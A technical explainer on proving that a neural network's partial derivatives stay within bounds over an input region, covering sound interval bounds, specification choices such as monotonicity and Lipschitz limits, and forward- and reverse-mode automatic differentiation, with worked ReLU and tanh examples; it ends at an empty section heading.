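# Verifying that a neural network's partial derivatives stay within a bound over an input region

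## Networks, derivatives and verification: the background

Robust sensitivity analysis of a neural network means proving that one of the network's partial derivatives stays within a stated limit at every point in a set of inputs. A partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed, so bounding it limits how strongly the output can react to that input. Any framework for training networks computes these derivatives at single points, but a region contains infinitely many points, so a claim about all of them needs a proof. Researchers borrow methods for this from program verification, which proves properties of software without running it on every input.

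Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) give several uses for derivative bounds in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a monograph on proofs of this kind. A cap on the derivative limits how much noise in an input can change the output. If the derivative is never negative, the output never falls as the input rises, which an employer would want from a hiring network that takes work experience as an input. A guaranteed range for gradients also helps a compiler choose a number format with enough bits to avoid overflow.

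### Networks and their partial derivatives

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer, without loops. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, and passes σ(z) to the next layer. The last layer usually stops at the weighted sum. In the notation of Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, layer i computes

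zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and hᵢ = σ(zᵢ), starting from h₀ = x,

where Wᵢ is the matrix of weights and bᵢ the vector of biases. Training fixes both, and verification starts from the trained network.

Three activation functions matter here. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives a gentler account of the first two.

| Activation | Formula | Slope | Range of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
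| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, z) | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 | 0 or 1, undefined at z = 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | above 0, at most 1/4 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 1 − tanh²(z) | above 0, at most 1 |

Take a network with two inputs, two tanh neurons and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, f = 2·tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂).

At the input (0.2, 0.3) the pre-activations are 0.5 and −0.1, and the output is 1.0239. Raise x₁ to 0.21 and the output becomes 1.0296, a rise of about 0.0057 for a step of 0.01, or 0.57 per unit. As the step shrinks, this ratio approaches the partial derivative, which the chain rule gives directly:

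∂f/∂x₁ = 2·(1 − tanh²(z₁)) − (1 − tanh²(z₂)) = 2 × 0.7864 − 0.9901 ≈ 0.583.

That number is specific to the point (0.2, 0.3). At (0, 0) the same derivative is 1, and at (0.5, 0.5) it is about −0.16, so a small increase in x₁ there lowers the output.

A network with several inputs and outputs has one partial derivative for each input-output pair, and the Jacobian is the matrix of all of them. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, write it as a product of weight matrices alternating with diagonal matrices of activation slopes. For one hidden layer it is W₂ΣW₁, where Σ has the slopes of the hidden neurons on its diagonal. Because the weights are constant, the Jacobian varies over a region only through the slopes, which depend on the pre-activations. Most methods for bounding a derivative use this fact.

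A ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere. If ReLU replaces tanh in the example, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2 at (0.2, 0.3), where only the first neuron is active, and 1 at (0.4, 0.3), where both are. It jumps at the line x₁ = x₂ and does not exist on that line. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* that existing software returns an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 as the slope of ReLU at zero. This does little harm in training, but a proof can't rest on an arbitrary choice. The usual remedy is the Clarke Jacobian, which is the set of all limits of ordinary Jacobians at nearby points, together with everything between those limits. For a single ReLU at zero, this set is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and a property has to hold for every member of it.

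### Why sampled derivatives prove nothing about a region

The obvious test is to compute the derivative at many points and look at the largest value. Consider a function of one input between 0 and 1, built from two ReLUs and a linear term:

g(x) = 0.1x + 5·ReLU(x − 0.52) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.53).

The slope of g is 0.1 except between 0.52 and 0.53, where the first ReLU is active, the second is not, and the slope is 5.1. Suppose the limit is 1, and an engineer checks the slope at every multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. All eleven checks return 0.1. The outputs at these points don't reveal the violation either, because g rises from 0.05 at x = 0.5 to 0.11 at x = 0.6, an average slope of 0.6, which is also under the limit. Random sampling is only somewhat better. A hundred points drawn uniformly from the same interval all miss the steep stretch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the stretch were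 a hundred times narrower, they would all miss it about 99% of the time.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used a construction of this kind against CLEVER, a method Weng and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. CLEVER measures the size of the gradient at random points near an input and uses these measurements to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, the smallest L such that the output changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs in the region. Goodfellow placed a staircase function in front of a network, so that each input value rounds to one of 255 levels per unit. The slope of a staircase is zero at almost every point, so CLEVER would score the combined function as nearly constant, however sensitive the network behind the staircase might be. Since CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite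 Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, he then replaced the jumps with steep, narrow ramps. Making the ramps narrower reduces the chance that any sample lands on one. The network loses only precision beyond 8 bits.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends the method on the grounds that it evaluates gradients at many randomly perturbed images, so some of them are likely to fall outside any area where the gradient is uninformative. The paper treats rounded inputs as a separate case. The defence is reasonable for ordinary networks, where there is little reason to expect Goodfellow's ramps. But sampling gives only an estimate, and one that is too low can make a network appear to satisfy a bound it violates. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had helped to write the CLEVER paper, acknowledge that a sampled value can fall below the true constant even after CLEVER's statistical correction,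 especially when the input has many dimensions. Sampling can still disprove a bound, since a single point with a slope of 5.1 shows that the limit of 1 does not hold.

### Specifications, sound bounds and complete methods

Singh and colleagues specify the property to be proved with two conditions. The precondition φ is the set of inputs for which the property must hold, usually a box with one interval per input. The postcondition ψ is the set of values that the checked quantity may take. For g, φ is the interval from 0 to 1 and ψ is the interval from −1 to 1, so the property holds if every slope of g over φ lies in ψ.

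Verifiers cannot check the slope at infinitely many points one by one, so they compute a range that contains all the slopes. Over φ, each of the two ReLUs in g has a slope between 0 and 1, so the slope of g is between 0.1 + 0 − 5 = −4.9 and 0.1 + 5 − 0 = 5.1. This bound is sound, meaning that it contains every value the slope takes, including the 5.1 that all eleven samples missed. It also contains values that never occur, because the calculation lets the two ReLU slopes vary independently. For example, a slope of −4.9 would require the second ReLU to be active while the first is inactive, but then x would have to be both above 0.53 and below 0.52.

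Such an enclosure is called an over-approximation. The general theory of computing with over-approximations is abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced for ordinary programs in 1977. The verifier replaces each operation in the program with an operation on sets whose result always contains the true results. If every step is sound, the whole chain is sound, so the methods extend to networks with many layers. A sound bound can still be too wide to prove anything, as is the range from minus infinity to plus infinity, which is a sound bound on any derivative. The difficulty is making the range narrow with a tolerable amount of computation, and Singh and colleagues describe this trade-off between precision and computation as the main consideration in designing a verifier.

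A verification method is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a violation. An incomplete method may fail to prove a property that is true. The monograph also uses "complete" for a way of representing sets that captures an operation exactly. Albarghouthi divides the field roughly into constraint-based techniques, which are complete, and abstraction-based techniques, which are approximate. Constraint-based techniques encode the network and the property as a system of constraints and solve it.

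Some verifiers give up completeness to reduce computation. In the worst case, each ReLU that can switch within the region doubles the number of on-off patterns to consider. Zhang and colleagues cite a result of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that, even with one hidden layer of ReLUs, finding the largest possible sum of absolute partial derivatives is equivalent to Max-Cut, a problem for which no fast general algorithm is known. Shi and colleagues report that local Lipschitz constants can be computed exactly for very small networks, up to tens of neurons in one of the methods they discuss. For larger networks, they expect only guaranteed upper bounds.

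### The three verdicts

A verifier can return one of three answers.

- **Proved.** The sound bound lies inside the postcondition. Every true value lies inside the bound, so the property holds at every point of the region.
- **Violated.** The verifier has found an input in the region at which the derivative lies outside the postcondition. That input is a counterexample, and anyone can check it by computing the derivative there.
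- **Unknown.** The verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

A proof can fail even when the property is true, as the function g shows. The computed bound on its slope runs from −4.9 to 5.1. Suppose we want to prove that the slope stays between −1 and 1, or that it is never negative. In both cases the bound extends outside the postcondition, so the proof fails. The first property is false, with x = 0.525 as a counterexample, but the second is true. Telling these cases apart requires either a point where the property breaks or a tighter bound.

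The opposite error is to treat "unknown" as a weak form of "proved" because a search for counterexamples found none. Such a search is sampling, so it has the same 37% chance of missing a stretch one-hundredth of the region wide.

### Where the problem came from

Interval bounds on derivatives predate the current interest in neural networks. Automatic differentiation mechanically transforms a program into one that also computes its derivatives. Singh and colleagues trace its combination with interval analysis to at least the early 1990s, citing Corliss and Rall on computing the range of derivatives (1991) and Bendtsen and Stauning's C++ package FADBAD (1996).

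Work on networks came later and began with shallow ones. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko derived local Lipschitz constants for two-layer networks with smooth activations. In 2018, Weng and colleagues published Fast-Lip, which bounds the Jacobian of a ReLU network layer by layer. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fast-Lip gives useful robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers. That same year they published RecurJac, a recursive method that gives much tighter bounds. The 2025 monograph describes RecurJac as limited to ReLU networks, but the original paper also covers sigmoid, tanh and other common activations.

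These methods were built for networks, mostly fully connected ones. From 2022, Laurel, Singh, Misailovic and their co-authors treated the derivative as the output of a program, which might contain a network, an image filter or a solver for differential equations. Their first tool, DeepJ, bounded Clarke Jacobians with intervals. Shi and colleagues, who extended the RecurJac line in the same year, observed that DeepJ concentrated on changes governed by a single number, such as the angle of a rotation, whereas their own method let many inputs vary at once. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) then reduced reasoning about derivatives of any order to reasoning about ordinary straight-line programs. This allowed the use of set representations that record how variables depend on one another, information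 that the interval bound on g discarded. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tightened the bounds further by handling each use of the chain, product or quotient rule as a single operation. It also used the phrase "robust sensitivity analysis" for bounding the sensitivity of a climate model over whole ranges of starting temperatures and parameters. Laurel's doctoral dissertation, *Static analysis of differentiable programs* (2024), joined the three pieces of work into one framework, which the monograph summarises.

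### The order of the work

A check of a derivative limit goes through five steps.

1. Write the limit as a property: choose the output and the input, fix the region φ, and fix the allowed values ψ.
2. Obtain a program that computes the derivative, by automatic differentiation of the network.
3. Bound the result of that program over the whole of φ, first with intervals and, if the range is too wide, with a more precise and more expensive method.
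4. Where the bound still crosses the limit, split the region into smaller parts and bound each one, or search for a counterexample.
5. Read the verdict, together with the region and the assumptions for which it holds.

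## Writing the sensitivity limit as a property to be proved

Most work on network verification concerns the output itself. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives local robustness as the most widely studied property: a classifier must assign the same, correct label to every input within a small distance of a sample. A sensitivity limit has the same logical form, a condition on every input in a region, but the condition applies to a partial derivative. Singh and colleagues write it as

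∂f/∂xᵢ(φ) ⊆ ψ_K, where ψ_K = {v : v ≤ K} and K > 0.

The left side is the set of all values that the derivative with respect to input i takes over the region φ. The property holds if none of them is above K.

This condition is one-sided. With K = 3, a derivative of −1000 satisfies it, although a network with that slope loses 10 units of output when the input rises by 0.01. The one-sided form does have a use. It guarantees that the output climbs by at most K per unit as the input rises, which is enough if only a climb is dangerous. But Singh and colleagues offer it as a limit on how sensitive f is to an input, and for that purpose a steep fall counts as much as a steep rise. The postcondition then has to be

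ψ = {v : −K ≤ v ≤ K}, or equivalently |∂f/∂xᵢ| ≤ K at every point of φ.

*Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025), which deals with networks that solve differential equations, bounds the absolute values of derivatives from the start. Bounding the absolute value rather than only the upper side adds little work for a verifier, since the methods that bound a derivative from above also bound it from below.

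### A running example

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6, z₂ = −x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, f = 2·ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂).

The region φ lets each input range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the property to prove is |∂f/∂x₁| ≤ 3 throughout φ.

Both pre-activations depend on the inputs only through the sum s = x₁ + x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1 over the region. Three cases cover all points in the region except those where a neuron switches.

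| Sum s = x₁ + x₂ | Active neuron | Output f | ∂f/∂x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ s < −0.1 | second | 2s + 0.2 | 2 |
| −0.1 < s < 0.6 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 < s ≤ 1 | first | 2s − 1.2 | 2 |

The two neurons are never active together, because s would have to be above 0.6 and below −0.1. So the derivative is 0 or 2 everywhere except on the lines s = −0.1 and s = 0.6, where f has kinks. At the kinks, the Clarke Jacobian adds only the values between 0 and 2. *LipBaB* (2021) uses the same fact for Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks. The largest norm always occurs at the Jacobian of some nearby differentiable point, so the kinks need no separate check. The largest true slope is therefore 2, which is 1 below the limit, so the property holds.

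The argument is complete, but it works only because the network is tiny. Twenty hidden ReLUs already have about a million on-off patterns. The example is useful because its true derivative values are known, so we can compare any bound a method computes with them.

### Choosing the region, the output, the units and K

Whether a network satisfies a derivative limit depends on the input region. In the running example, if both inputs range only from 0 to 0.25, the output is always 0, so even the limit K = 0 holds.

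It also matters which other inputs may vary, because a partial derivative usually depends on all of them. If x₂ is held at 0.3 while x₁ ranges from −0.3 to 0.2, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0 throughout. If x₂ also varies over its full range, the derivative reaches 2. Singh and colleagues report that an earlier monotonicity check by Shi and colleagues varied one feature at a time and held the rest fixed. Singh and colleagues let five features vary together in their own check, which is a stronger claim for a box of the same size and harder to prove.

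An input region can be local, meaning it is built around a sample input, or global, meaning it is defined without reference to any sample. A global property gives a stronger guarantee. It is hard to write for images or text, where a single pixel or token has no clear meaning, but easy for a table of ages and incomes.

Their check of this kind concerns a network that predicts a person's income level from census records. Before training, each feature was standardised (shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The region is a box that extends the same distance along every feature allowed to vary, and a radius of 0.4 around the average person corresponds to the ranges below. Each range is 0.8 standardised units wide, so dividing its width by 0.8 gives the size of one standardised unit in the feature's original units. The last column converts a slope of 0.5 per standardised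 unit to those original units.

| Feature | Range at radius 0.4 | One standardised unit | A slope of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 33.2 to 44.1 years | 13.6 years | 0.037 per year |
| Education level | 9.05 to 11.1 | 2.6 levels | 0.20 per level |
| Capital gain | −1,900 to 4,060 dollars | 7,450 dollars | 0.067 per 1,000 dollars |
| Capital loss | −73.7 to 249 dollars | 403 dollars | 1.2 per 1,000 dollars |
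| Hours per week | 35.5 to 45.4 hours | 12.4 hours | 0.040 per hour |

Using the same K for every feature sets different limits in natural units. It allows a thousand dollars of capital loss to move the score about eighteen times as much as a thousand dollars of capital gain. Whoever sets the limit should choose it in natural units, then multiply it by the size of the feature's standardised unit to get the K for the verifier. For example, a limit of 0.02 per year of age becomes a K of 0.27.

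The region also contains impossible inputs, such as a capital gain of −1,900 dollars. The dataset records gains and losses as separate, non-negative amounts. A proof over the whole region is still valid for the real people in it. But the proof may fail because of an input with a negative gain, and such a counterexample would not show that the property fails for any real person. Cutting the range off at zero removes these inputs and gives the verifier a smaller region to check. Education level has a milder version of the problem, because the dataset records it in whole numbers and only 10 and 11 fall within the range of 9.05 to 11.1.

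The choice of output also matters. A two-class classifier usually converts a score to a probability with a sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so by the chain rule a limit of K on the score's slope implies a limit of K/4 on the probability's slope. The reverse does not hold, because the score can be very steep where the classifier is confident and still satisfy the limit on the probability. At a score of 6, the probability is 0.9975 and the sigmoid's slope is about 0.0025, so a score slope of 10 gives a probability slope of 0.025, compared with 2.5 at a score of 0. A limit on the probability's slope is therefore acceptable if people use only the probability, but not if another program takes the raw score as its input.

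*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty in logistic regression, where the score is linear in the inputs but a feature's effect on the predicted risk varies from person to person. This difficulty does not affect the sign of the derivative. Because the sigmoid's slope is always positive, the probability rises with an input exactly where the score does.

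The value of K should come from the change in output that the application can tolerate. Suppose a one-year error in age may move the predicted probability by at most one percentage point. Limiting the score's derivative to 0.04 per year, or about 0.54 per standardised unit, is sufficient because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. This K is stricter than necessary for most people, since the slope reaches 1/4 only at a score of 0. An engineer could instead bound the derivative of the probability directly, but the verifier would then have to handle one more nonlinear function. Another option is to find the smallest K that the verifier can prove, which is an equally valid bound, and then compare it with the tolerance.

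### From a limit on slopes to a limit on changes

A derivative concerns infinitely small steps, whereas users care about finite ones. A bound over a whole box connects the two. Suppose that |∂f/∂xⱼ| ≤ Kⱼ everywhere in the box, for each input j that varies. Pick two points x and y in the box and move from x to y in a straight line, so that the position at time t, between 0 and 1, is x + t(y − x). By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

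Σⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ · (yⱼ − xⱼ),

with the derivatives taken at the current position. Each term has a size of at most Kⱼ|yⱼ − xⱼ|. The trip takes one unit of time, so adding up the rate along the way gives

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ Σⱼ Kⱼ|xⱼ − yⱼ|.

The line may run along a kink, where this form of the chain rule does not apply. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, handle such cases by comparing each point with nearby differentiable points, and the inequality still holds. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every pair of points in the box, applying it to two points that differ by a tiny step in input j alone shows that the derivative there is at most Kⱼ in size.

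In the running example, a limit of 3 on both derivatives means that the output can differ by at most 3 + 3 = 6 between opposite corners of the region. The actual difference is 2.6, from 0.8 at (0.5, 0.5) to −1.8 at (−0.5, −0.5). Part of the gap arises because the limit is 3 but the largest slope is only 2. The rest arises because the inequality uses the maximum slope for the whole distance, while the output is flat along a strip between the two corners.

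Scholbeck and colleagues argue that analysts should stop using derivatives to interpret nonlinear models. A derivative describes the tangent at one point, and the function may bend away from that tangent well before the input changes by a whole unit. They recommend the forward difference, which is the change in the prediction when the input moves by a chosen step h. Their objection is sound for a derivative at a single point but not for a bound over a region, because K·h limits the forward difference however much the function bends, provided the entire step stays inside the region. The income box covers about 11 years of age, so a limit proved there does not apply to a comparison between two people 20 years apart.

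The inequality also needs the region to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Boxes are convex, but unions of boxes usually aren't. Let φ consist of the interval from 0 to 1 and the interval from 2 to 3, and take

r(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 1.2) − 10·ReLU(x − 1.8).

The slope of r is 0 at every point of φ, yet r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 6, because r increases in the gap. Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for an arbitrary open set, but their proof follows the straight segment from x to y, so the segment must lie in the set. Singh and colleagues also omit this condition when they derive a Lipschitz bound from a gradient bound. Their income check uses a separate box around each of 100 people, so a limit proved on all 100 boxes restricts how the score changes within each box, but not how it differs between two people whose boxes lie apart. If a region is connected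 but not convex, a weaker inequality still holds, with the distance along a path inside the region replacing the straight-line distance.

Categorical inputs are an extreme case. Networks usually receive them in one-hot form, with a separate input for each category that is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. In the income network, 81 of the 87 inputs are of this kind. Because such an input can only be 0 or 1, the set of possible inputs is not convex. The slope can be 0 at both values even though the output differs greatly between them, just as r is flat on both sides of its climb. Singh and colleagues hold these 81 inputs fixed, so their derivative bounds don't cover changes of category.

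Letting the one-hot inputs run over the whole interval from 0 to 1 makes the region convex again. Moving someone from category a to category b then changes the output by at most Kₐ + K_b. The bound is valid but can be far too pessimistic, because the region now includes people who are half in one category and half in another. Consider a spike,

h(u) = 20·ReLU(u − 0.4) − 40·ReLU(u − 0.5) + 20·ReLU(u − 0.6),

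which rises to 2 at u = 0.5 and returns to 0 at u = 0.6. Since h(0) = h(1) = 0, the category has no effect at all on real inputs, yet no limit below 20 on the slope holds. Scholbeck and colleagues report that analysts often compute the effect of a category as the difference between the prediction for that category and the prediction for a reference category, with everything else unchanged. A verifier can bound this difference over a box of the continuous inputs by comparing two copies of the network. That is a property of outputs, and it answers the question directly.

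### Other conditions on derivatives

The same template covers several other properties that Singh and colleagues list. What changes is the checked quantity or the set of allowed values.

| Property | Checked quantity | Allowed values | Consequence on a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided limit | ∂f/∂xᵢ | −K ≤ v ≤ K | the output changes by at most K per unit of xᵢ |
| Monotonicity (increasing) | ∂f/∂xᵢ | v ≥ 0 | the output never falls as xᵢ rises |
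| Ranking | ∂f/∂x₁ − ∂f/∂x₂ | v > 0 | the slope in x₁ is always the larger |
| Gradient norm | ‖∇f‖ | v ≤ L | the output changes by at most L times the distance moved |
| Range | ∂f/∂xᵢ | l ≤ v ≤ u | the output rises by between l and u per unit of xᵢ |

Monotonicity constrains only the sign of the derivative. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that regulators require it in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. He defines the property over pairs of input points. If x′ differs from x only by a higher value in one coordinate, the output at x′ must be at least the output at x. To check this definition directly, a verifier has to analyze two linked copies of the network. The derivative form is equivalent on a box and involves only one point at a time.

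The problem is hard in either form. Wurm shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. A counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm decides every case quickly. Proving that an output stays in an interval has the same worst-case difficulty. The running example is monotone in both inputs because its derivatives are never negative.

Wurm also considers a requirement that the output not depend on a secret input at all. If the input region is a box and the secret input is continuous, this amounts to a derivative limit of K = 0. He calls it the wrong specification for a trained model, because a network trained on data in which the secret correlates with anything will fail it, typically by a margin too small to matter. Practitioners want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret. A small positive K is one way to express this, although Wurm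 does not analyse that formulation.

Singh and colleagues intend a ranking property as a proof that one input feature is always more salient than another. In practice, they suggest, a verifier can show that the largest value of ∂f/∂x₂ over the region is below the smallest value of ∂f/∂x₁. This condition is sufficient for the ranking but not necessary. For f = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + x₁, ∂f/∂x₂ is 0 or 3, and ∂f/∂x₁ is 1 or 4. The comparison of extremes fails because 3 is above 1, but at any given point ∂f/∂x₁ exceeds ∂f/∂x₂ by exactly 1. Bounding the difference ∂f/∂x₁ − ∂f/∂x₂ directly would prove the ranking, provided that the method tracks that both derivatives contain the same ReLU slope.

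The ranking property has the same sign problem as the one-sided limit. It ranks an input with a slope of −10 below an input with a slope of 0.1, even though the output is far more sensitive to the first input. If salience means strength of influence, the property should compare absolute values.

A limit on the gradient norm combines all the inputs into one number, the local Lipschitz constant. The right norm depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. If the distance is the largest change in any single input, as it is for a box with equal sides, the matching gradient norm is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. In the running example, this sum is 2 + 2 = 4 wherever a neuron is active. Moving from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5) changes each input by 0.2 and the output by 0.8, four times the distance. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, over a suitable region, the Lipschitz constant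 always equals the largest value of the matching gradient norm.

The sum of the separate limits Kⱼ is always a Lipschitz bound, but the separate limits can't be recovered from that bound. A Lipschitz constant of 4 allows slopes of 2 and 2 but also slopes of 4 and 0, so it can't show that the output is insensitive to a particular input. For a requirement about one feature, such as age, the partial derivative is the appropriate quantity to bound.

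Range analysis aims to find the smallest interval that contains every value of the derivative, which is 0 to 2 in the running example. This is an optimisation problem, so K need not be chosen in advance, and any sound bound gives at least a loose answer. The same enclosure can be used to check several properties. If a verifier has shown that a derivative lies between −0.1 and 2.5, the two-sided limit holds for every K of 2.5 or more, but monotonicity remains undecided.

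### Sensitivity defined without derivatives

Other researchers use "sensitivity" for quantities that are not derivatives, so a result about one may not apply to another. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) defines the maximum sensitivity at an input as the largest deviation of the output when the input moves by at most δ. Some earlier authors had used the expected deviation, averaged over inputs and weights. Xiang and colleagues accept the average for tasks such as choosing weights but reject it as unsound for safety verification, because individual deviations can be large even when the average is small.

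By the inequality for finite steps, a derivative bound limits the maximum sensitivity. The converse fails because a function can be steep over a stretch too short to change the output much. The function g from the sampling example has a slope of 5.1 between 0.52 and 0.53 and of 0.1 everywhere else. At x = 0.525 with δ = 0.1, the output deviates by at most 0.035, or 0.35 per unit of input. With δ = 0.001, it deviates by at most 0.0051, or 5.1 per unit. If input errors of 0.1 are the only concern, the deviation is the more relevant measure, and a derivative limit of 1 would reject a function that is harmless in use. If errors may be of any size, a derivative limit is preferable because it covers them all without a choice of δ.

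Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, define the sensitivity of a classifier to a feature as the smallest change to that feature alone that alters the predicted label. A smaller number therefore means a more sensitive network. They also describe an asymmetric variant with separate limits for increases and decreases, which can expose a bias in one direction.

Suppose the running example labels an input positive when f is above 0. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 0.8, and lowering x₁ alone changes the label once x₁ reaches 0.1, a decrease of 0.4. Raising x₁ only increases the output, so it can't change the label. At (0.5, 0.11) the output is 0.02, and a decrease of 0.01 in x₁ is enough. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2 at both points, but the second label changes after a decrease one-fortieth as large because the output starts closer to the threshold. A derivative bound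 can therefore guarantee that a label won't change only when combined with the output's distance from the threshold. With a limit of 3, changing the label at (0.5, 0.5) by moving x₁ alone requires a move of at least 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

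## Obtaining the derivatives by automatic differentiation

A verifier that bounds a program's outputs can also bound derivatives if a program outputs them. Automatic differentiation (AD) produces such a program by pairing each operation in the original code with one that computes its derivative. For example, Singh and colleagues turn a program for y = sin(x) + x into one that also computes its derivative, cos(x) + 1.

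To differentiate the running example with respect to x₁, AD adds one line for each line of the network. A dot marks a derivative with respect to x₁, and H(z) is the slope of ReLU at z.

| Original line | Added line |
|---|---|
| z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 | ż₁ = 1 |
| z₂ = −x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 | ż₂ = −1 |
| f = 2·ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂) | ḟ = 2·H(z₁)·ż₁ − 2·H(z₂)·ż₂ |

Substituting ż₁ and ż₂ gives ḟ = 2·H(z₁) + 2·H(z₂). The limit |∂f/∂x₁| ≤ 3 now means that the output ḟ lies between −3 and 3 for every input in φ, which is an ordinary property of a program's output. The position paper *Abstract Interpretation of Automatic Differentiation* makes the general point that AD code is a composition of basic numeric operations, so the set representations that verifiers already use for programs apply to it.

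Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, contrast AD with numerical and symbolic differentiation. Numerical differentiation divides f(x + h) − f(x) by a small step h, which gives only an approximation. It is also a poor basis for a proof, because bounding f(x + h) and f(x) separately gives a very loose bound on the slope. In the running example, the output ranges from −1.8 to 0.8 over φ, so a verifier that bounds them separately can conclude only that the two values differ by at most about 2.6. Dividing by h = 0.001 gives a slope bound of about 2,600. Symbolic differentiation produces an exact formula, but the formula can grow exponentially because the product rule copies whole subexpressions. AD applies the same differentiation rules to one operation at a time and reuses the stored intermediate values.

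### Forward mode

Forward mode computes each value together with its derivative, from the inputs to the outputs. A convenient notation is the dual number a + bε, where a is the value, b is the derivative, and ε is a symbol with ε² = 0. The arithmetic is

- (a + bε) + (c + dε) = (a + c) + (b + d)ε
- (a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε
- (a + bε)/(c + dε) = a/c + ((bc − ad)/c²)ε
- g(a + bε) = g(a) + g′(a)·b·ε, for a differentiable function g.

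In the product, the term bdε² vanishes and the product rule remains. The last line is the chain rule.

A small tanh network from Laurel and colleagues shows the procedure. Its inputs are two pixels with brightness 0.95 and 0.2, and a parameter α changes the contrast of the image before the network receives it:

x₁′ = (0.95 − 0.5α)/(1 − α), x₂′ = (0.2 − 0.5α)/(1 − α).

The full formula also clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1, which has no effect at α = 0. The network then has two layers of tanh neurons:

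h₁ = tanh(x₁′ + x₂′), h₂ = tanh(x₁′ − x₂′), y₁ = tanh(h₁ + h₂), y₂ = tanh(h₁ − h₂).

To find how the outputs change with contrast at α = 0, we start with α = 0 + 1ε. The original pixels are constants, so their ε parts are 0. The division rule then gives x₁′ = (0.95 − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) = 0.95 + 0.45ε, and the pass continues through the network.

| Quantity | Value | Derivative with respect to α |
|---|---|---|
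| x₁′ | 0.950 | 0.450 |
| x₂′ | 0.200 | −0.300 |
| x₁′ + x₂′ | 1.150 | 0.150 |
| x₁′ − x₂′ | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| h₁ | 0.818 | 0.050 |
| h₂ | 0.635 | 0.447 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 1.453 | 0.497 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 0.183 | −0.398 |
| y₁ | 0.896 | 0.098 |
| y₂ | 0.181 | −0.385 |

A single pass gives the derivatives of both outputs. To cover a whole range of α, Laurel and colleagues replace the two numbers in each dual number with intervals.

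Baydin and colleagues note that the starting derivatives can be any vector, not just a single 1 with zeros elsewhere, and that one pass still gives the derivative in that direction. This helps with the ranking property, because starting with 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂ makes the program compute the difference ∂f/∂x₁ − ∂f/∂x₂ directly. In the earlier example f = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + x₁, the sum x₁ + x₂ then has derivative 1 − 1 = 0. The ReLU term therefore contributes 0 whatever its slope, and the result is exactly 1, so even a crude bound proves the ranking.

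### Reverse mode

Reverse mode fixes an output instead of an input. It runs the network forward and stores every intermediate value, then works backward, computing the derivative of the chosen output with respect to each of these values. If a value affects the output along several paths, its derivative is the sum of the contributions from those paths. The backward pass for y₁ in the same network is as follows, with rounded entries.

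| Quantity q | How to obtain ∂y₁/∂q | ∂y₁/∂q |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | starting value | 1 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 1 − y₁² | 0.197 |
| h₁ and h₂ | both enter the sum with weight 1 | 0.197 each |
| x₁′ + x₂′ | 0.197 × (1 − h₁²) | 0.065 |
| x₁′ − x₂′ | 0.197 × (1 − h₂²) | 0.117 |
| x₁′ | 0.065 + 0.117 | 0.183 |
| x₂′ | 0.065 − 0.117 | −0.052 |
| α | 0.183 × 0.45 + (−0.052) × (−0.3) | 0.098 |

The last entry matches the forward-mode result. This pass has also produced the derivatives with respect to both pixels, but the derivatives of y₂ need a separate backward pass. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in training, is reverse mode applied to the training error.

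### Choosing a mode

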